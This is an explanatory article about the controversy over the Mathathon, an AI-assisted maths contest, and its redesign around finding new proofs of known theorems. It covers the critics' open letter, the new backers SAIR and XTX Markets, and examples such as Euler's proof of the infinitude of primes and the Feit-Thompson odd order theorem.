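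Tao told Quanta in an email that there was "less disagreement between them than might initially have been reported", because everybody involved wanted to move mathematics forward. This somewhat understates the disagreement, since the letter's signatories had told the students to give up a "harmful enterprise entirely". But it fits the specific complaints about the contest, most of which concerned rules the organisers could change. The signatories who agreed to talk may also have been more moderate than the rest.

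The open problems were the hardest point to compromise on, because even a correct solution might ruin the work of someone outside the contest. Mayla Ward, one of the signatories, suggested looking for new proofs of old results. This was better than a partial compromise, because a team can improve the proof of a known theorem without taking the theorem away from anyone. Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, said they realised "you didn't have to solve an open problem to push mathematics forward".

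Some signatories might have dismissed the idea as cosmetic if it had come from the organisers rather than a critic. The organisers gave up the $2 million in credits and the promise in their website's heading, "solve an open problem". The critics in the talks dropped their demand to cancel the event and accepted that students would spend a weekend doing mathematics with AI.

Zhao still saw "a big divide" in October. By his count, 2,000 mathematicians had signed the letter and 2,000 people had applied to take part or to judge. These figures don't show that opinion was evenly split. Signing took a minute, whereas applicants wanted a place in the contest for themselves. Outsiders also had to be research mathematicians to sign, but the home page set no such condition for applicants. Some people may have done both, such as a mathematician who disliked the rules but was willing to judge.

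### The joint statement and the new format

The organisers and critics published their joint statement on Tao's blog on September 28, 18 days after OpenAI withdrew. The new format has three stages, according to Quanta Magazine:

1. The organisers publish a list of problems.
2. Participants work on them for 40 hours, "hackathon style".
3. Mentors then help selected teams to improve and write up their work over two more months.

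The public list improves on the original plan, in which the teams apparently chose their own problems, so outsiders could not prepare. With a list, a specialist can tell the organisers that a good modern proof already exists, or that a colleague is about to publish one. The organisers can also look for mentors and judges who know those subjects. If they publish the list early enough, teams can study the existing proofs beforehand and spend the 40 hours on new ideas.

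The follow-up period is shorter than the six months 凤凰网 reported for the original plan. Two months with a mentor may still help a student more than six months of extra computing, because a good mentor can quickly see whether an idea is new and where an argument is likely to fail.

Mentoring also takes mathematicians' time, though much less. If 20 teams advanced and each met a mentor for two hours a week over eight weeks, mentoring would take 320 hours, or about 9% of the 3,500 hours estimated earlier for checking a hundred manuscripts from the original contest. The mentors would also have agreed to the work in advance. It is unclear whether the organisers planned to pay them.

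### The new backers

The contest's new backers, Tao's Society for Artificial Intelligence Research (SAIR) and the trading firm XTX Markets, have their own interests in AI in mathematics. In 2023, XTX Markets set up a $10 million prize fund to encourage people to create a publicly shared AI model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. But XTX makes its money from trading and SAIR is a nonprofit, so neither would gain much from an impressive proof by Claude or ChatGPT.

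UCLA's *Mathematicians develop their own AI tools amid concerns over commercial models* describes Open Math OS, a platform from Tao's nonprofit, SAIR, that gives mathematicians access to open-source AI models, cloud computing and ways to work together. Tao demonstrated it while researchers were worried about how companies handle their discoveries and data. If the Mathathon's teams used it, they could avoid sending half-finished proofs to a company working on similar problems, but open models are usually some months behind the best commercial ones. It is unclear which models the organisers chose.

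SAIR had already run a contest on settled questions, the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*. It used data from the Equational Theories Project, a collaboration that worked out which simple algebraic laws imply which others. One such law is $x\cdot y=y\cdot x$, which makes the order of multiplication irrelevant. The project had already settled all of the 22 million or so questions on its list. Tao hoped the winning entries would capture the most productive techniques for answering them, and perhaps some that would also work on other types of problem. Teams in the redesigned Mathathon also start from known answers and look for better ways to reach them.

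Tao therefore helped settle the dispute and leads the organisation that took over much of the contest. The event appears as the "Caltech x SAIR Mathathon" in the notes to the Learning Curve episode, which link to a page on SAIR's competition site. SAIR seems to have become a co-host, with a larger formal role than Anthropic or OpenAI ever had. Tao had a mild conflict of interest, because SAIR gained a well-known event from the settlement. But critics who objected to AI companies' influence would probably find a nonprofit led by a mathematician much easier to accept.

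### Why anyone would prove a theorem twice

A new proof can be worth having even if nobody doubts the old one, because it may prove more than its author intended. The standard example is the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid proved it by multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1. The result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors are not on the list.

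About two thousand years later, in 1737, Leonhard Euler found a completely different proof. It relies on the equation

$$\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots\right)\left(1+\tfrac13+\tfrac19+\cdots\right)\left(1+\tfrac15+\tfrac1{25}+\cdots\right)\cdots=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\cdots$$

The left side has one bracket for each prime. Multiplying out the brackets gives each fraction $1/n$ exactly once, because every whole number is a product of primes in only one way. The sum on the right grows without limit. But each bracket on the left has a finite value (2 for the first, 3/2 for the second and 5/4 for the third), so a finite number of brackets would have a finite product. So there must be infinitely many primes.

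Euler's proof also shows how common the primes are. The sum $\frac12+\frac13+\frac15+\frac17+\cdots$ over the primes grows without limit, whereas the same sum over the square numbers, $1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots$, never reaches 1.65. In that sense there are more primes than squares. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet extended the method to show, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. Euclid's argument doesn't extend to that case in any simple way. Replacing each $1/n$ in Euler's sum over all positive integers with $1/n^s$ gives the Riemann zeta function, so the Riemann hypothesis also grew out of this second proof of an ancient theorem.

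### The proof that filled a journal issue

Zhao has begun a list of existing proofs that are long and hard to understand. One is Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof of the odd order theorem, which states that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. The proof takes up the whole Fall 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*.

A group is solvable if one can take it apart, layer by layer, into pieces in which the order of the operations doesn't matter. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle form a solvable group. Three of them are rotations (counting the one that leaves the triangle alone), and these give the same result in any order. If one ignores the rotations, all that remains is whether the triangle has been flipped over, which gives a second such layer. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, can't be taken apart in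 this way. Feit and Thompson proved that every finite group that isn't solvable has an even number of elements.

Feit and Thompson's theorem was the starting point for much of the classification of finite simple groups, and its proof is 255 pages long. They assumed that the theorem was false and studied the smallest group that would violate it. They worked out in great detail how the parts of this group would have to fit together, until they reached a contradiction. The proof is particularly hard to read because the group doesn't exist, so a reader who is unsure about a step can't test it on an example.

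In 1984 Thomas Peterfalvi found a simpler argument for the final chapter of the proof, and in the following decades he and others reworked the rest in two short books. The revised proof is clearer but still very long. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof after about six years' work. The theorem was therefore not in doubt, and a team that set out to improve the proof could concentrate on finding a shorter or clearer one.

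Experts have worked on those 255 pages for six decades, so no team is likely to reduce them to ten in a weekend. A simpler argument for one chapter, like Peterfalvi's, is a more realistic goal and would still help later readers. With a mentor, a team might be able to turn such an argument into a readable paper in two months.

### Problems with judging new proofs

A new proof is not necessarily valuable. Elisha Loomis's book *The Pythagorean Proposition* contains 370 proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, and few readers would want them all. The judges would have to decide whether a proof is shorter, needs less background, covers more cases or better explains why the theorem is true. These aims can conflict, since a proof can be very short because it relies on a difficult theorem.

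A proof can also be circular. Someone could "prove" the odd order theorem in a few lines by checking the finished list of finite simple groups, but mathematicians used the odd order theorem to complete that list. An AI model could easily produce an argument like this, and a student might not notice. Requiring a formal proof wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a team could cite an earlier formal proof of the same theorem and the computer would accept it. The organisers would need to state which results each team may assume.

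The risk of missing citations may even be greater than it was with open problems. A famous theorem can have dozens of published proofs, and a model may reproduce one from its training data without citing it. The team would then be presenting somebody else's work as new, which is what Melanie Matchett Wood and others had complained about in OpenAI's papers. A mentor who knows the literature is the best protection against this, but teams that don't advance to the last stage may never have one.

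Even a very good new proof has traditionally earned its author less credit than a new theorem. Sanderson had proposed on Tao's blog that this should change, ten days before the joint statement appeared there, though it is unclear whether he knew about the talks. One of his reasons was that outsiders may think proof-generating machines make mathematicians obsolete, and rewarding explanations would help show them what else mathematicians contribute. The redesigned contest could be a small trial of his idea if the judges give the prizes to the clearest work.

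### How far the redesign answers the critics

The table compares the two formats on the main concerns in the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*. The ratings apply to the outline that Quanta reported. The detailed rules could well resolve some of the concerns marked as partly met.

| Concern | Original contest | Redesigned contest | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scooping researchers and racing to solve conjectures | Teams attack open problems | Teams look for new proofs of known results on a public list | Met |
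| Influence of AI companies | Anthropic and OpenAI promise $2 million in credits | SAIR and XTX Markets provide funding and logistics | Met |
| Misleading claims about AI and conjectures | The website asks about a mathematician's role "when AI can solve conjectures faster" | Solving conjectures is no longer the aim | Met |
| Companies taking credit for students' work | No stated rule on who may announce results | No AI company is a sponsor, but teams may still use commercial models | Partly met |
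| Other mathematicians having to check the results | Later prizes depend on outside verification | The theorems are already proved, but the new proofs need checking | Partly met |
| Forty hours being too short | 40 hours, then reportedly six months for some teams | 40 hours, then two months with mentors for some teams | Partly met |
| No duty to publish | Teams need not post their results | Some teams write up their results | Partly met |
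| Harm to participants' reputations | Critics warn students about taking part | Some of the critics support the event | Partly met |
| Credits that most mathematicians could never afford | $20,000 per team | The teams' budget is not known, and the contest can't change what everyone else can afford | Untouched |
| AI companies' own announcements | Outside the organisers' control | Outside the organisers' control | Untouched |

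The first rating has a small exception, because some mathematicians spend years simplifying old proofs and a team could still simplify one before they do. Those mathematicians would at least see from the public list that somebody else was about to try.

The change in the task also does more to reduce the burden of checking than the rating suggests. When a team's proof of an open conjecture might be right, people whose own work depends on the conjecture have to find out whether it is. The odd order theorem remains true even if a team's new proof of it has a mistake, so mathematicians can keep using the theorem and read the new proofs when they have time, or ignore them.

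The last row concerns the letter's most serious charge, which a student contest could do little to address. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts eight days after the joint statement.

### Whether the contest took place

The organisers planned to hold the redesigned contest in mid-November, but it is unclear whether they did. The Learning Curve episode came out after the announcement of the Riemann hypothesis proof on November 20, but its notes list no winners or results. No participant list or proof from the contest seems to have appeared by early December.

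The organisers had already moved the date twice and may have postponed it again. Or it may have gone ahead with little publicity, since a new proof of an old theorem is unlikely to make the news, especially in the same month as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If the teams met in mid-November, those selected for the last stage would have until about mid-January 2027 to finish their papers.
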